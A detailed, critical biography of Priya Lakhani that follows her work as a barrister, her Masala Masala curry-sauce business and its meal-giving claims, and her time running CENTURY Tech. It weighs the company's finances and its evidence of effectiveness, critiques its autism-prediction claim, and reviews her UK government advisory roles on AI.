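# Priya Lakhani's career from barrister and food entrepreneur to founder of CENTURY Tech

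## Law, Masala Masala and the OBE, to 2014

Priya Lakhani is the British founder and chief executive of CENTURY Tech, which sells artificial intelligence (AI) learning software to schools and colleges. She has also advised the UK government on AI and science, and she comments on AI for the BBC. Before founding CENTURY Tech, she practised as a barrister and then ran Masala Masala, a brand of Indian cooking sauces.

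### Libel and privacy work for the press

Lakhani grew up in Hale, Cheshire. In Mishcon de Reya's *Jazz Shaper* (2023), a radio interview, she recalled teachers telling her that she would never be a barrister because she was female, from an ethnic minority and not clever enough for Oxford or Cambridge. She told a similar story that year in *CEO's mission to make AI a force for good in classrooms*, Jessica Hill's profile for the newspaper FE Week, but there the teachers' reason was that she was "brown and female". Lakhani is the only source for both versions.

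She went on to study law, and told Hill that she did 20 work placements when other law students had two or three. The published profiles do not name her university or chambers (the shared offices from which most barristers practise), or give the year she was called to the Bar, which is when a person formally becomes a barrister.

Asians in Tech's *Priya Lakhani*, a short career biography, gives the fullest description of her legal work, listing libel, privacy and reporting restrictions for the press. Libel is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and reporting restrictions are the rules and court orders that limit what newspapers may print about a case. The biography also says she represented a newspaper in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, at 25. Based on her age in press coverage from 2009, that would have been in 2006 or 2007. A barrister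 that young would most likely have been a junior member of the newspaper's legal team, but the biography names neither the paper nor the case, so the claim is hard to check.

### A chilled curry sauce

Lakhani left the Bar in 2008. In a 2009 profile in the trade magazine The Grocer, she told Alex Beckett that she had enjoyed the work but that her "true calling" was business. Her hours as a barrister left little time to cook in the evening, and she could not find a supermarket sauce to match the curries she had grown up with. Shops already sold plenty of Indian sauces, from brands such as Patak's and Loyd Grossman, but she saw a gap in the chiller cabinet, where customers could buy fresh pasta sauce but no Indian equivalent.

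She researched the food industry at weekends and wrote a business plan, which she described in *Masala Masala* (2009), an interview with the business website Startups. She estimated that developing the product and winning a supermarket deal would cost £25,000. If no big customer signed up within the first few months, she planned to shelve the project until the industry was ready for it.

When Lakhani looked for someone to make the sauces, manufacturers and suppliers laughed her "out of the door", she said, and some wanted to charge her double because the company was new. Nobody would give a start-up credit, so she paid for goods before they arrived. Once a supermarket had signed, she used more of her savings and a bank overdraft to maintain cash flow, and she took no loans or outside investment. Her mother, Dipa Lakhani, whose cooking inspired the recipes, owned part of the company and worked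 as its creative director.

The first range had three sauces, daal, shahi and karahi, in tubs that sold for £2.99. The sauces were made with fresh ingredients and no additives or preservatives, which shortened their shelf life, but each tub was meant to feed four people at one sitting. Lakhani's market research included handing out samples to commuters from an illegally parked van. She told Beckett that her one negotiating strategy with supermarket buyers was to make them taste the product.

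Masala Masala launched in September 2008, just before the recession became official. Harvey Nichols took the sauces six weeks later, and Harrods was another early stockist. According to the Startups interview, Waitrose was "on board within three months", but Beckett dates the Waitrose and Ocado listings to March 2009, about six months after the launch. Both could be right if Waitrose agreed to the deal around the end of 2008 and put the tubs on its shelves in the spring. Budgens also stocked the sauces by the time Startups profiled Lakhani again later in 2009, in a piece now online as *Priya Lakhani* (2021).

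New Start's *Enterprising Young Brits get their rewards at the IoD*, an account of an awards ceremony in March 2009, claims much wider distribution, with the sauces on sale in more than 30 countries seven months after Lakhani set up the company. No other account supports this, and it is hard to reconcile with the chilled sauces' short shelf life. The trade and business press of the time mentions only British retailers.

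Beckett reported sales of about 50,000 tubs since the launch. At the shelf price, that comes to roughly £150,000, including the retailers' share. Startups expected the company to make a profit from the autumn of 2009, but the profiles do not report its turnover or whether it became profitable. That October, Lakhani planned to sell more through the shops that already stocked the brand before approaching other supermarkets, while her mother worked on new products. A year later, Startups placed Masala Masala 29th in its 2010 ranking of new companies (*29. Masala Masala*, 2010).

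### One pot, one meal

From early on, Lakhani promised that for every pot of sauce sold, a homeless person in India would get a hot meal. She ran the scheme as the Masala Masala Project, through an arrangement with a charity in Mumbai, and by the time she spoke to Beckett it had spread to south-east India. Its five trustees included Steven Esom, a former managing director of Waitrose, whose knowledge of retail she called "invaluable". She hoped to open a hospital within two years if one more retailer took the sauces. Later accounts of the charity mention schools but no hospital.

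The project did not become a registered charity until 10 August 2010. It later changed its name to SOCO and widened its aims, according to the *SOCO* entry in the Charity Commission's register. Under SOCO's "one=one" scheme, any business could pick a product line and donate profits from it to SOCO's partner charities, so that each sale paid for one benefit, such as a meal or a vaccine. The register lists SOCO's areas of operation as India, Kenya, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic.

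Published totals for this giving vary considerably. The table lists them, along with the government's biography of Lakhani, *Priya Lakhani OBE*.

| Account | Date | Meals | Other aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckett | 2009 | One promised for each of about 50,000 tubs sold | None mentioned |
| *Priya Lakhani* | 2016 update | More than one million | 35,000 vaccinations |
| Asians in Tech | Undated, 2018 or later | "Millions" | 35,000 vaccinations |
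| Mishcon de Reya | May 2023 | More than three million | "Thousands" of vaccines |
| Hill | 2023 | More than three million | "Thousands" of vaccines, several schools |
| *Priya Lakhani OBE* | Undated, 2019 or later | "Millions" | "Thousands" of vaccinations, several schools |

The two figures of three million probably come from the same source. Hill and the presenter of the Mishcon de Reya interview described the meals, the vaccines and the mother's recipe in nearly the same words, which suggests that both drew on a biography from Lakhani or her company. It is also unclear how one million became three. Lakhani had stopped running the business by the end of 2012 and the charity closed in February 2014, so even the 2016 total came after the charity had ended. "More than one million" could mean three million, but it would be an odd way to put it.

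In the only official figures, SOCO had an income of £2,000 in the year to March 2011 and spent the same amount. It took in and spent nothing in each of the next two years. The Charity Commission did not require accounts from SOCO, so the Commission has no breakdown of the spending. Spread over a million meals, £2,000 is a fifth of a penny each, so the registered charity cannot have paid for them.

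The totals could still be correct. The promise was nearly two years old when the charity was registered, and the company may have paid the Mumbai charity directly throughout. SOCO also described businesses as giving to its partner charities, so some money may never have passed through SOCO's accounts. But at the original rate of one meal per pot, a million meals would have required sales of a million pots, 20 times the number Beckett reported in 2009, and three million meals would have required 60 times Beckett's number. Other companies' products could have made up some of the difference, though none of the accounts names a company that took part. Receipts from the company or a count from the partner charities would settle the matter. Without them, the totals are best treated as claims by Lakhani and her businesses.

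### Leaving the company

Lakhani stepped down as chief executive in December 2012, according to the 2016 update to her Startups profile. The site's earlier report on her OBE, *Michael Acton Smith and Priya Lakhani awarded OBEs in New Year Honours*, gives the same date but says only that she "moved on". Hill wrote that she "wound up her involvement". *Priya Lakhani OBE*, her booking page at the speakers' agency JLA, goes further and says she "built and sold a successful food brand".

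These accounts could all be true, since a founder can resign as chief executive and sell her shares later. But the agency gives no buyer, price or date for the sale, and its page is promotional. No known company filing shows which version is right. Small signs suggest the business was fading by then. Startups, reporting on the honour a year after she left, referred to sauces that "were sold" by Ocado and Waitrose, and the charity ceased to exist on 15 February 2014. These signs are far from proof, since a new owner might have dropped the charity and kept the brand. The safest statement is that Lakhani stopped running Masala Masala in December 2012 and that the sale remains unconfirmed.

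### The 2009 award, the Entrepreneurs' Forum and the OBE

Lakhani won her first national award on 24 March 2009, when the company was about half a year old. It was the Business category of the Enterprising Young Brits Awards, for entrepreneurs aged 30 and under. The Make Your Mark campaign ran the awards with support from the Institute of Directors, the Daily Mail, the Treasury and the business department (Onrec, *Lucian Tarnowski wins Global Enterprising Award*, 2009). Twenty finalists competed in five categories, and each pitched to a panel of judges on the morning of the ceremony.

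This is almost certainly the prize that later biographies call "Business Entrepreneur of the Year", and that Beckett called the Daily Mail's Young Entrepreneur of the Year. The government's biography says she received it from the Chancellor. Alistair Darling, then Chancellor, did present the awards, but according to New Start the judges were entrepreneurs and representatives of the campaign and its backers.

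After the coalition government took office in 2010, Lakhani joined the Entrepreneurs' Forum, a group that advised the business secretary, Vince Cable, on enterprise. Other members included the investors Julie Meyer and James Caan. The profiles do not date her appointment, though Hill implies she was a member by about 2012. The bank Julius Baer, in its profile of Lakhani, calls the role a place on the business department's advisory board. By her account, she was at a forum meeting when she heard the remark about school leavers' poor literacy and numeracy that led her to found CENTURY Tech.

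Lakhani was made an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the 2014 New Year Honours. The official list, *New Year's Honours 2014*, describes her as an entrepreneur and cites her "For services to Business, community and Voluntary Initiatives." The government's announcement of 30 December 2013, *The New Year's Honours 2014*, identifies her as the founder of Masala Masala and a member of the Entrepreneurs' Forum, and does not mention CENTURY Tech. According to the announcement, an OBE recognises a distinguished regional or county-wide role in any field, and independent committees choose the recipients from nominations by the public and government departments.

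Some later coverage gives the wrong reason for the honour. *Indian-origin edtech chief Priya Lakhani on new UK panel for future tech*, a Press Trust of India report published by ThePrint in December 2022, attributes it to her work in technology. The citation mentions neither technology nor education, and the timing also counts against this explanation. CENTURY Tech was less than a year old when the list came out, going by the April 2013 launch date Startups reported that winter, and Lakhani told Mishcon de Reya that the company did not release its learning platform until 2015.

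## CENTURY Tech, from 2013 to 2026

### From a minister's remark to a company

At the Entrepreneurs' Forum in about 2012, Lakhani heard Matt Hancock, then a junior minister working across the business and education departments, say that 20 per cent of people finished formal education without the skills to get a good job. She told Hill it was a "wake up moment" because she had spent four years funding schools abroad that copied the British model.

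Lakhani visited British schools, some at the top of the league tables and some in serious difficulty. *'ADHD is my superpower'*, Zlata Rodionova's profile of her for The Independent, dates these visits to 2012. Lakhani found that teachers were worn out by marking and gave the same lesson to pupils of very different abilities, and she thought AI could help with both problems. She knew something about AI from her work as a BBC commentator but had no technical degree. According to Rodionova, she had studied law at Queen Mary, New York University and University College London (UCL), and had worked as a barrister for the newspaper group Newsquest. So she took several online courses and, by her own account, spent two years learning how AI works, including the calculus behind neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples).

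Published founding dates for the company range from 2013 to 2015. Rodionova's profile gives both 2014 and 2015. Lakhani told MPs in January 2019 that CENTURY began "five years ago", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTURY-TECH LIMITED (08482934)* gives the legal founding date as 10 April 2013.

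The chronology Lakhani gave Mishcon de Reya explains most of the confusion over dates. She had the idea in 2013 and released the platform in 2015. In 2018 she switched on its recommendation engine, which chooses what each pupil studies next, and schools began to subscribe. The company therefore dates from 2013, two years before the platform's release. The 2014 date matches none of these events and may be rounded.

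### How CENTURY chooses the next lesson

Pupils on CENTURY work through "nuggets", short lessons of slides and videos with six to ten questions. The software records their answers, how long they spend on each question and how they swipe and tap the screen. Lakhani calls this a telemetry system, meaning one that collects measurements automatically.

The company then cleans the records, which in most such projects means removing errors and duplicates. It uses them to train a supervised model, which learns by adjusting its predictions to fit past cases with known outcomes. Lakhani did not tell Mishcon de Reya which outcome CENTURY's model predicts. A typical system would use a pupil's earlier answers to estimate the chance that they will get a question right. The recommendation engine could then skip a topic the pupil already knows, or go back to an easier one if the pupil lacks the groundwork.

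Teachers see the results on a dashboard. In its 2022 final report, the Times Education Commission, an inquiry run by The Times, described a class at St John's primary school in Wigan. In one science lesson, a pupil was learning about vitamins while another studied the arm muscles. Pupils could press an emoji button to show how they felt about the work. When a boy studying grammar chose a frustrated face, the software was meant to go over the material more slowly. His teacher could see who needed help and who needed harder tasks.

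Lakhani told the MPs that CENTURY "learns how the brain learns" and tracks pupils' focus and memory. But the software only records what pupils do on a screen, so it has to infer focus and memory from signs such as slow answers or mistakes on topics the pupil had previously got right.

The recommendation engine was not ready until the platform had run for three years, because the data to train it did not exist. Schools kept most evidence of how pupils learned in exercise books, which they threw away every year. From 2015 to 2018, CENTURY gave schools subject content and recorded how pupils used it. The company could then clean the data and train the model.

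The recommendation engine picks from existing lessons, whereas generative AI, such as a chatbot, writes a new answer each time. In May 2023, when an interviewer asked about a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, Lakhani corrected him and called CENTURY's AI "non-generative". CENTURY Tech's *GCSE Outcomes* (2025), a study of one school's exam results, describes the same adaptive lessons and teacher dashboards and mentions no generative features, although it is not a full product guide.

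### Investors, losses and control

Lakhani first sought money from venture capital funds. They turned her down, she said, because she was "not a former Google engineer". One investor called her "sweetheart" and asked her to explain AI. Another investor handed her a hotel key card at their sixth meeting, and someone in Cambridge shouted at her to go home and stop wasting everyone's time. After looking at figures on diversity in venture capital, she turned to wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage the fortunes of rich families. She also used SEIS and EIS, two government schemes that give tax relief to people who invest in small companies.

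Rodionova reported £2.1 million of investment from individuals. That was probably an early total or a single round, since Lakhani told the MPs in January 2019 that the company had spent more than £6 million developing the platform. Hill reported that the company had raised £22 million by early 2023. CompTrack's *CENTURY-TECH LIMITED*, a page on a company-data site, lists share issues worth £20.25 million, the last in October 2022. The page contains obvious placeholder figures for revenue, so its total is only rough support for Hill's figure.

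Much of that money has covered losses. Hill found that the company had lost £16.5 million since it began, including £3.3 million in 2021-22. Lakhani replied that the losses were the investment being spent, that the company needed no more funding rounds and that it was "on the path to break even".

The company does not publish its turnover, but Hill's reporting implies that it was no more than £10.2 million. CENTURY Tech filed accounts as a "small" company, which meant meeting two of three tests: turnover of no more than £10.2 million, a balance sheet of no more than £5.1 million, and fewer than 50 employees. It had 120 staff, so it failed the third test and must have met the other two.

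The latest accounts on the register in early 2026 ran to 31 March 2025. Endole's *Century-Tech Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, lists assets of £2.73 million and liabilities of £7.04 million, a shortfall of about £4.3 million, up from about £2.25 million a year earlier. The increase implies a loss of roughly £2 million for the year, or more if shareholders put in new money, so the company had not broken even two years after Lakhani spoke to Hill.

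A company with a shortfall like this may still be able to pay its bills. Software companies often count subscriptions paid in advance as liabilities because they still owe customers the service. Some of CENTURY Tech's liabilities are probably loans, since in February 2024 it registered a charge, which gives a lender a claim on a company's assets. The accounts to March 2026 are due by 31 December 2026. Endole has no staff figure for March 2025, but its data imply that the company had 111 employees in March 2024.

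Lakhani leads the company but, according to CompTrack, holds only 16.2 per cent of its shares. The next largest holder it lists, Sinclair Beecham, has 11.7 per cent. The company had about 70 shareholders in January 2026. The register then named three people with significant influence or control, all of them directors: Lakhani, Richard Little and Lord Knight, a former Labour schools minister.

Hill calls CENTURY Tech a social enterprise, and Lakhani described it to the MPs as "a complete social impact venture". It is legally an ordinary private limited company, a form social enterprises can take, but its register entry shows no commitment to spend its income on a social purpose.

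### Schools, colleges and countries

CENTURY spread slowly in British schools. Lakhani told MPs that the company had done more business abroad in 14 days than in five years in the UK. She blamed a fragmented market of some 26,000 schools, many of which had already bought technology that disappointed them.

By 2022 almost 1,000 schools in England used the platform, at 50p per student a month, according to the Times Education Commission. In a version of the profile for FE Week's sister paper, Schools Week, Hill put the number at 1,200, three-quarters of them state schools, and said prices started at £1,200 for primaries and £3,500 for secondaries. The two sets of prices are consistent, because £1,200 would cover 200 pupils for a year at 50p a month each.

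The company also moved into further education, where many students have to retake GCSE English and maths. It part-funded the development of tests and study plans for these students, and Hill reported that 74 per cent of colleges had adopted the platform. CENTURY Tech's *Impact of Liverpool City Region’s CENTURY pilot* later described a scheme that gave more than 40 schools access to the platform. Rodionova mentioned a plan to bring CENTURY to 700 schools in Belgium over five years, but the later profiles do not say whether that happened.

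The worldwide figures are harder to compare. Hill gives 1.2 million students in 55 countries. Her profile probably dates from early 2023, because it calls the company ten years old and describes Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes as still facing prison, which Holmes entered that May. FE Week describes the 1.2 million as students who have ever used CENTURY, while the wording in Schools Week suggests current users. In a 2025 talk, Lakhani said "over 140 countries". The company may have grown quickly, but a country could also count because of a single school or user, so the two country counts do not establish how much its reach increased.

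### Evidence that pupils learn more

The best-known result comes from six colleges where, according to Hill, an "initial evaluation" showed that ten minutes a week on CENTURY led to twice the national rate of progress. She did not name its author or say how many students took part, and no published version is known. The evaluation seems to have compared students with a national average. A comparison with similar students at the same colleges who did not use the platform would be fairer, because students who log in every week are probably also more likely to attend lessons and do their homework.

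"Twice the national progress" may also be a smaller gain than it sounds, because students retaking GCSEs tend to improve by only a fraction of a grade. *Driving Progress with CENTURY at Middlesbrough College*, CENTURY Tech's interview with the college, gives a maths progress score of 0.09 for 2022-23. Doubling that would add less than a tenth of a grade. The score tripled to 0.27 the next year, when the college actively promoted CENTURY, and the English score rose from 0.23 to 0.38. These are real improvements, but a before-and-after comparison at one college cannot separate the effect of the software from that of new teachers, a different intake or anything else that changed.

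*GCSE Outcomes*, which is more detailed, covers 234 pupils at Brighton Hill Community School in Basingstoke and sorts them by the share of term weeks in which they used CENTURY over five years. The most regular users averaged 60.3 points on Attainment 8, a score based on results in eight GCSE subjects, while the least regular averaged 35.1. The company advertises this difference as "25 more" points for its top users.

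The school's overall result makes it unlikely that the software caused most of that gap. The three groups combined averaged about 47.5, against 45.9 nationally. If CENTURY had added 25 points for the most regular users, who made up almost a third of the year group, it would have raised the school's average by about eight points. Without CENTURY, the school would then have been well below the national average, even though it had fewer pupils from poor families than most. More likely, hard-working pupils used CENTURY more and would have done well anyway.

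CENTURY Tech also compared pupils' grades with those of children nationally who had similar test scores at the end of primary school, which is a better method because it accounts for where pupils started. Of the pupils who answered at least nine questions a day, 77 per cent did at least half a grade better than expected in English and maths, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. But only 30 pupils answered that many, and the comparison still does not account for motivation.

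Two other parts of the study are weaker. The company says that disadvantaged pupils who used CENTURY for 25 minutes a week "matched" their better-off classmates, but this rests on 14 pupils. It also compares the keenest disadvantaged pupils with all the better-off ones, however little they used the platform. The main statistical test appears to treat the data as 700 separate results, which is exactly three subject grades for each of the 234 pupils, minus two missing science grades. Grades from the same pupil are not independent, so the test overstates how certain the result is.

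CENTURY Tech has also reported a link between regular use and higher scores at one group of academies in the 2023-24 SATs, the tests at the end of primary school. This is again a correlation found by the company that sells the product.

When Schools Week asked about independent evidence, Lakhani cited a study by Nesta, an innovation charity, which she said showed a 20 to 30 per cent improvement in adults' digital skills. Nesta's *Harnessing data for evaluation* describes a CENTURY project for adults, but CENTURY's own staff carried out the evaluation, the courses were in English and maths, and the 20 to 30 per cent figure does not appear, so she may have meant a different study. In the project Nesta describes, CENTURY analysed data from 515 learners and found that their scores improved and that they completed more of the course than its other users did. It surveyed 70 learners at the start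 and 68 at the end, and there was no randomised control group.

A randomised controlled trial would give much stronger evidence. Researchers would choose by lottery which schools or classes got CENTURY, so that keen pupils were spread evenly between the groups, and then compare exam results. Hill reported in 2023 that no such trial existed, and none is known to have appeared since.

Lakhani had explained her objection to the House of Commons Education Committee in 2019. The company had spoken early on to the Education Endowment Foundation, which tests teaching methods. But she said a trial would mean freezing the software for a year, and that no investor would pay a company "to sit still". She preferred UCL's Educate programme, which helps education companies analyse their results quickly.

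Her objection has some merit for a start-up that is still changing its product every month, but it is weaker for a platform that schools have paid for since 2018. A trial could compare schools with and without CENTURY, even as the company keeps updating it, to show whether buying the product helps.

### The autism claim

In about 2021 Lakhani claimed that CENTURY's AI could predict with 96 per cent accuracy whether a child was autistic. Stephen Downes (2022) wrote in a post on his education blog, *Can AI predict autism with 96% accuracy?*, that the Times Education Commission had repeated the claim in its interim report. Downes had not seen the paywalled report and relied on a quotation from another critic, Richard Taylor. According to that quotation, the AI made its prediction from how children tapped an iPad screen. Taylor argued that diagnosing autism is medically complex and that such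 a claim needed "verifiable evidence", which Downes doubted would appear.

Lakhani later told Hill that the company had compared pupils' behaviour on the platform with school records of special needs, and that for autism the patterns were "overwhelming". The software was therefore matching school records, which would count autistic children without a diagnosis as not autistic. If the software flagged one of these children, the company would score a correct answer as a mistake.

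She also said the tool was "not a diagnostic" and that experts had persuaded her it was not an appropriate way to diagnose autism, though it might one day help a human assessor. She would not publish the company's studies because they were "commercially sensitive". She said she would "love to" do a full study with academics and an autism charity, but this depended on time and resources. No such study is known to have appeared.

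Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of children tested and the number of errors, because those figures would reveal little about how the software works. It could justify keeping the model's design private.

"96 per cent accuracy" means very little without those numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 pupils are autistic, which is within the range of 1.5 to 3 per cent for mainstream schools that Professor Sue Fletcher-Watson gave in evidence to the UK Parliament. If the software is right 96 per cent of the time for both autistic and non-autistic pupils, it correctly flags about 19 of the 20 autistic pupils. It also wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other 980, or about 39 children, so about two out of three flagged pupils would not be autistic. A program that never flagged anyone would miss all 20 autistic pupils and still be 98 per cent accurate.

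Researchers therefore usually report both sensitivity, the share of autistic children a test finds, and specificity, the share of other children it correctly clears. Duke University's *Tablet-based AI App Measures Multiple Behavioral Indicators to Screen for Autism* does this for an app that researchers tried on 475 young children. Doctors later diagnosed 49 of them with autism, and the app had picked out 43 of those, a sensitivity of 87.8 per cent. That is lower than Lakhani's figure, but outsiders can tell what it measures.

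Even a well-tested app would be only one part of an assessment. The UK government's research review, *Identifying and supporting the needs of autistic children and young people*, favours identification by professionals from several disciplines, in line with national health guidelines.

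## Government advice, broadcasting and views on AI, 2018 to 2026

### The Institute for Ethical AI in Education

In 2018, the year CENTURY Tech switched on its recommendation engine, Lakhani helped to found the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, which advised schools on how to choose such software. She developed the idea that summer with Sir Anthony Seldon, then vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, and the AI scientist Rose Luckin. They launched the institute at Buckingham in October.

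The education magazine Tes reported the launch. Seldon told the magazine that "we are sleepwalking into the biggest danger that young people have faced" and accused technology companies of making "shamefully high profits". Lakhani, who ran a technology company, was more measured, saying that learners and educators must be protected from the risks of unethical AI.

The Institute had no power to compel schools or suppliers. Microsoft, the publishers Pearson and McGraw Hill, the private-school group Nord Anglia and a charitable foundation funded it, according to the University of Buckingham's *The Institute for Ethical AI in Education*. Companies that sell to schools therefore helped pay for advice on what schools should buy. Lord Knight, who was a director of CENTURY Tech by 2026, sat on the Institute's advisory council.

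Lakhani co-signed the foreword to the Institute's February 2020 interim report, *Towards a shared Vision of Ethical AI in Education*. The Institute then interviewed experts, held eight roundtables (three for young people), and brought together more than 200 specialists at an online summit. By March 2021 it had published *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, and then closed on the timetable its founders had suggested.

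The framework is a checklist for head teachers and others who buy AI. Its nine objectives cover educational goals, assessment, workload, equity, learners' autonomy, privacy, accountability, understanding of AI and ethical design. Each objective comes with questions for the buyer. On equity, for example, schools should insist that suppliers explain how they reduce bias in their products and training data. On autonomy, they should ask for confirmation that a product does not encourage addiction. The Institute urged all suppliers to meet the requirements by September 2021. It relied on buyers to enforce them, since a company that could not answer the questions would lose sales.

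The framework only works if schools can judge the answers they get. A head teacher can ask about bias in training data but may struggle to tell whether a confident reply is a good one, and the framework has no pass mark or outside inspection.

Under the framework, a school should ask why a supplier needs any data that could count as health data, and how learners benefit. Those questions apply to CENTURY Tech's claim, made at about the same time, that its software could infer autism from the way a child taps a screen. But the framework only requires suppliers to satisfy buyers, not the public, so Lakhani's later refusal to publish the company's studies did not breach it.

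It is hard to say which parts of the framework are Lakhani's. She co-founded the Institute and signed the interim foreword, but the final text drew on the interviews, roundtables and summit held in 2020, and Tom Moule ran the work day to day.

### The AI Council

Lakhani joined the government's AI Council in August 2019. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* gives the dates of this and her later official posts.

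| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Member, AI Council | August 2019 to July 2023 |
| Trustee and England representative, Unboxed (a UK-wide arts and science festival) | September 2020 to November 2022 |
| Member, Digital Economy Council | February 2021 to April 2023 |
| Non-executive director, Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | April 2021 to April 2023 |
| Expert supporting the Vallance review | December 2022 to March 2023 |
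| Member, Council for Science and Technology (CST) | From February 2025 |

The AI Council was an advisory body with no watchdog role or statutory powers, so ministers were free to ignore its advice. According to the UK government's *AI Council* page, its remit included "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, improving skills and working out how organisations could share data safely and legally. Members sat as individuals and did not formally represent their employers.

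The AI Council's main piece of advice was its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021. It made 16 recommendations and called for a national AI strategy backed by at least a decade of investment. The chapter closest to Lakhani's field proposed that every child should leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, including what questions to ask and what risks to look for. To achieve this, the Council wanted teaching materials for every age group, a training programme for all teachers with a firm deadline, and an online academy open to the public. It expected full curriculum changes to take perhaps ten years.

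These proposals were about teaching pupils to understand AI and would not have required schools to buy software like CENTURY. Other recommendations were closer to Lakhani's commercial interests. The Council wanted AI start-ups to have better access to data, computing power and funding, and the public sector to become better at buying AI. Any British AI company stood to gain from that, and several other members also worked for technology businesses. The roadmap lists Lakhani as one of 20 members and also reflects the views of more than 100 outside experts, but it does not attribute any recommendation to her.

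In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the Council sent the government a memo on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots. A subgroup led by the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence followed it with a briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), on how Britain could build its own capability.

That April, members of the AI Council discussed the government's white paper on AI regulation with the minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, and heard about a new Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Lakhani sent her apologies, according to the minutes (AI Council, 2023). She also missed the council's last meeting, on 21 June. These two absences came at the end of a four-year term, so they are not much of a guide to her contribution.

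The government announced the AI Council's closure on 7 July 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice, *AI Council* (2023), said that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of advisers would take over. It credited the Council with a key role in the National AI Strategy and the white paper, and said the government would keep drawing on former members' expertise. The government did not do so with all of them, at least at first. Dame Wendy Hall, another former member, told a UK parliamentary committee that she no longer had an official role and learned what the government was doing on AI only through the press.

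### The DCMS board

Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, appointed Lakhani as a non-executive member of the DCMS board in April 2021. Non-executive members advise a department and scrutinise its work but do not manage it or make its policy. DCMS was then responsible for digital policy and jointly ran the Office for AI, which served as the AI Council's secretariat. For two years, Lakhani sat on both the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government on AI, and the board of one of the departments the council advised.

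DCMS (2021) opened its biography of her with a description of CENTURY Tech, so her interest in the subject was public. The department did not explain in the announcement how it would handle any conflict between the two roles.

The appointment was for three years but ended after two. The register lists no reason. The most likely explanation is that the government reorganised Whitehall in February 2023, moving digital policy from DCMS to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Lakhani's seat on the Digital Economy Council ended in the same month as her board post, which is consistent with this explanation.

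Her GOV.UK profile, *Priya Lakhani OBE*, still listed her as a "Non-executive board member" in June 2026. The page is almost certainly out of date, because its biography matches the 2021 announcement word for word and omits her later appointment to the CST. The register also lists the board post among her previous appointments.

### The Vallance review

In late 2022 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, commissioned a series of reports on how Britain should regulate new technologies. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, led the work. Lakhani and Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, helped him with the first report, on digital technologies. HM Government (2023) said the two worked "hand-in-hand with industry" to find barriers to innovation, and thanked them for their "comprehensive work".

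In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) made nine recommendations, the first of which was a regulatory sandbox for AI, to open within six months. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product on real customers for a limited time, under close supervision and with some rules relaxed. Vallance wanted several regulators to run this one together and commit to a joint decision at the end of each trial, so that a company would not have to persuade each regulator separately. The regulators would then use what they learned to improve the rules.

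Vallance's most contentious recommendation was to let companies mine publicly available material for any purpose, including copyrighted work, and to apply copyright law to what AI produced. Companies train generative AI on huge amounts of text and images, much of it protected by copyright, and he argued that restricting training data would put Britain at a disadvantage. The obvious objection is that writers and artists may lose income when a company trains on their work, even if the AI never reproduces it closely enough to infringe copyright.

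The government accepted all nine recommendations, but its detailed reply was more cautious. On copyright, it promised a code of practice by the summer of 2023, under which AI companies that signed up could expect a "reasonable licence" from rights holders. Licences usually have to be paid for, whereas Vallance seemed to have free access in mind. The code never appeared, and in February 2024 the government said AI companies and rights holders had failed to agree on one.

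Progress on the sandbox was also slow. The government said it would start preparing one with regulators immediately. More than two years later, the Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting summary, June 2025* (2025) shows members still discussing innovators who struggled to work across several regulators. They suggested a "one-stop-shop" and better links between sandboxes. Lakhani, by then a member, did not attend the meeting.

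A less prominent recommendation was more relevant to businesses like CENTURY Tech. Vallance asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to clarify who is legally responsible for personal data when an organisation uses another company's AI, and when the supplier may reuse that data to improve its models. CENTURY Tech trains its recommendation engine on pupils' records, so it had an obvious interest in the answer. Clearer rules would not necessarily be looser, and they would also benefit schools and parents. The government agreed in principle but left the matter to the regulator.

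Vallance also advised against regulating emerging digital technologies too early, which he presented as the clear view of industry. That is a weak basis for such general advice, because companies have a commercial reason to prefer later regulation and do not suffer all the harm their products may cause. But he also urged regulators to build expertise so they could act at the right time.

Lakhani helped to prepare the report, but Vallance presented it in his own name. Neither the report nor the government's reply separates her advice from his or Clifford's, so the report's positions on copyright and the timing of regulation should not be read as her personal views.

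### The Council for Science and Technology

Lakhani joined the Council for Science and Technology in February 2025 as one of eight new members. Founded in 1993, the council is the government's most senior advisory body on science and technology. The Prime Minister appoints its members, who advise the Prime Minister and Cabinet on questions that cut across departments. According to the council's *Ways of working*, members are unpaid apart from expenses and give about two days a month. They lead small project groups and draft the advice themselves, and the Prime Minister replies in writing.

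Since Lakhani joined, the Council for Science and Technology has published advice on preventing illness, adapting to climate change and building a British industry to design AI chips. None of it can be traced to her, partly because the council's minutes do not record who made each remark.

Membership of the Council for Science and Technology was Lakhani's only current official post in the register's March 2026 edition. The council's log of changes to the register shows no sign of her leaving by 30 June 2026, and a standard three-year term would run until February 2028, so she is very probably still a member in December 2026.

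Her entry in the register lists her role as chief executive of CENTURY Tech, her shares in the company, her BBC work, a small holding in Enterprise Alumni and some investment funds. In March 2026 the entry was still marked "last reviewed" in January 2025, although members are supposed to report possible conflicts every year. Several colleagues' entries were just as old, so this looks more like slow record-keeping than anything particular to her.

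Council for Science and Technology rules require members to tell the chairs about a conflict of interest in advance and withdraw from the discussion. At the new members' first official meeting, in March 2025, the Department for Education's chief scientific adviser discussed the government's plans to widen opportunity. Members advised on subjects including the adoption of AI and digital skills, according to the council's *Meeting summary, March 2025* (2025). Lakhani attended, but the summary does not record whether she spoke on this item or stepped out.

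There is a reasonable case for her taking part, because she knows how schools use AI and a general conversation is very different from awarding a contract. But her company stands to sell more if schools adopt more AI, and her advice would be more credible if the published summary noted how the chairs had dealt with that interest.

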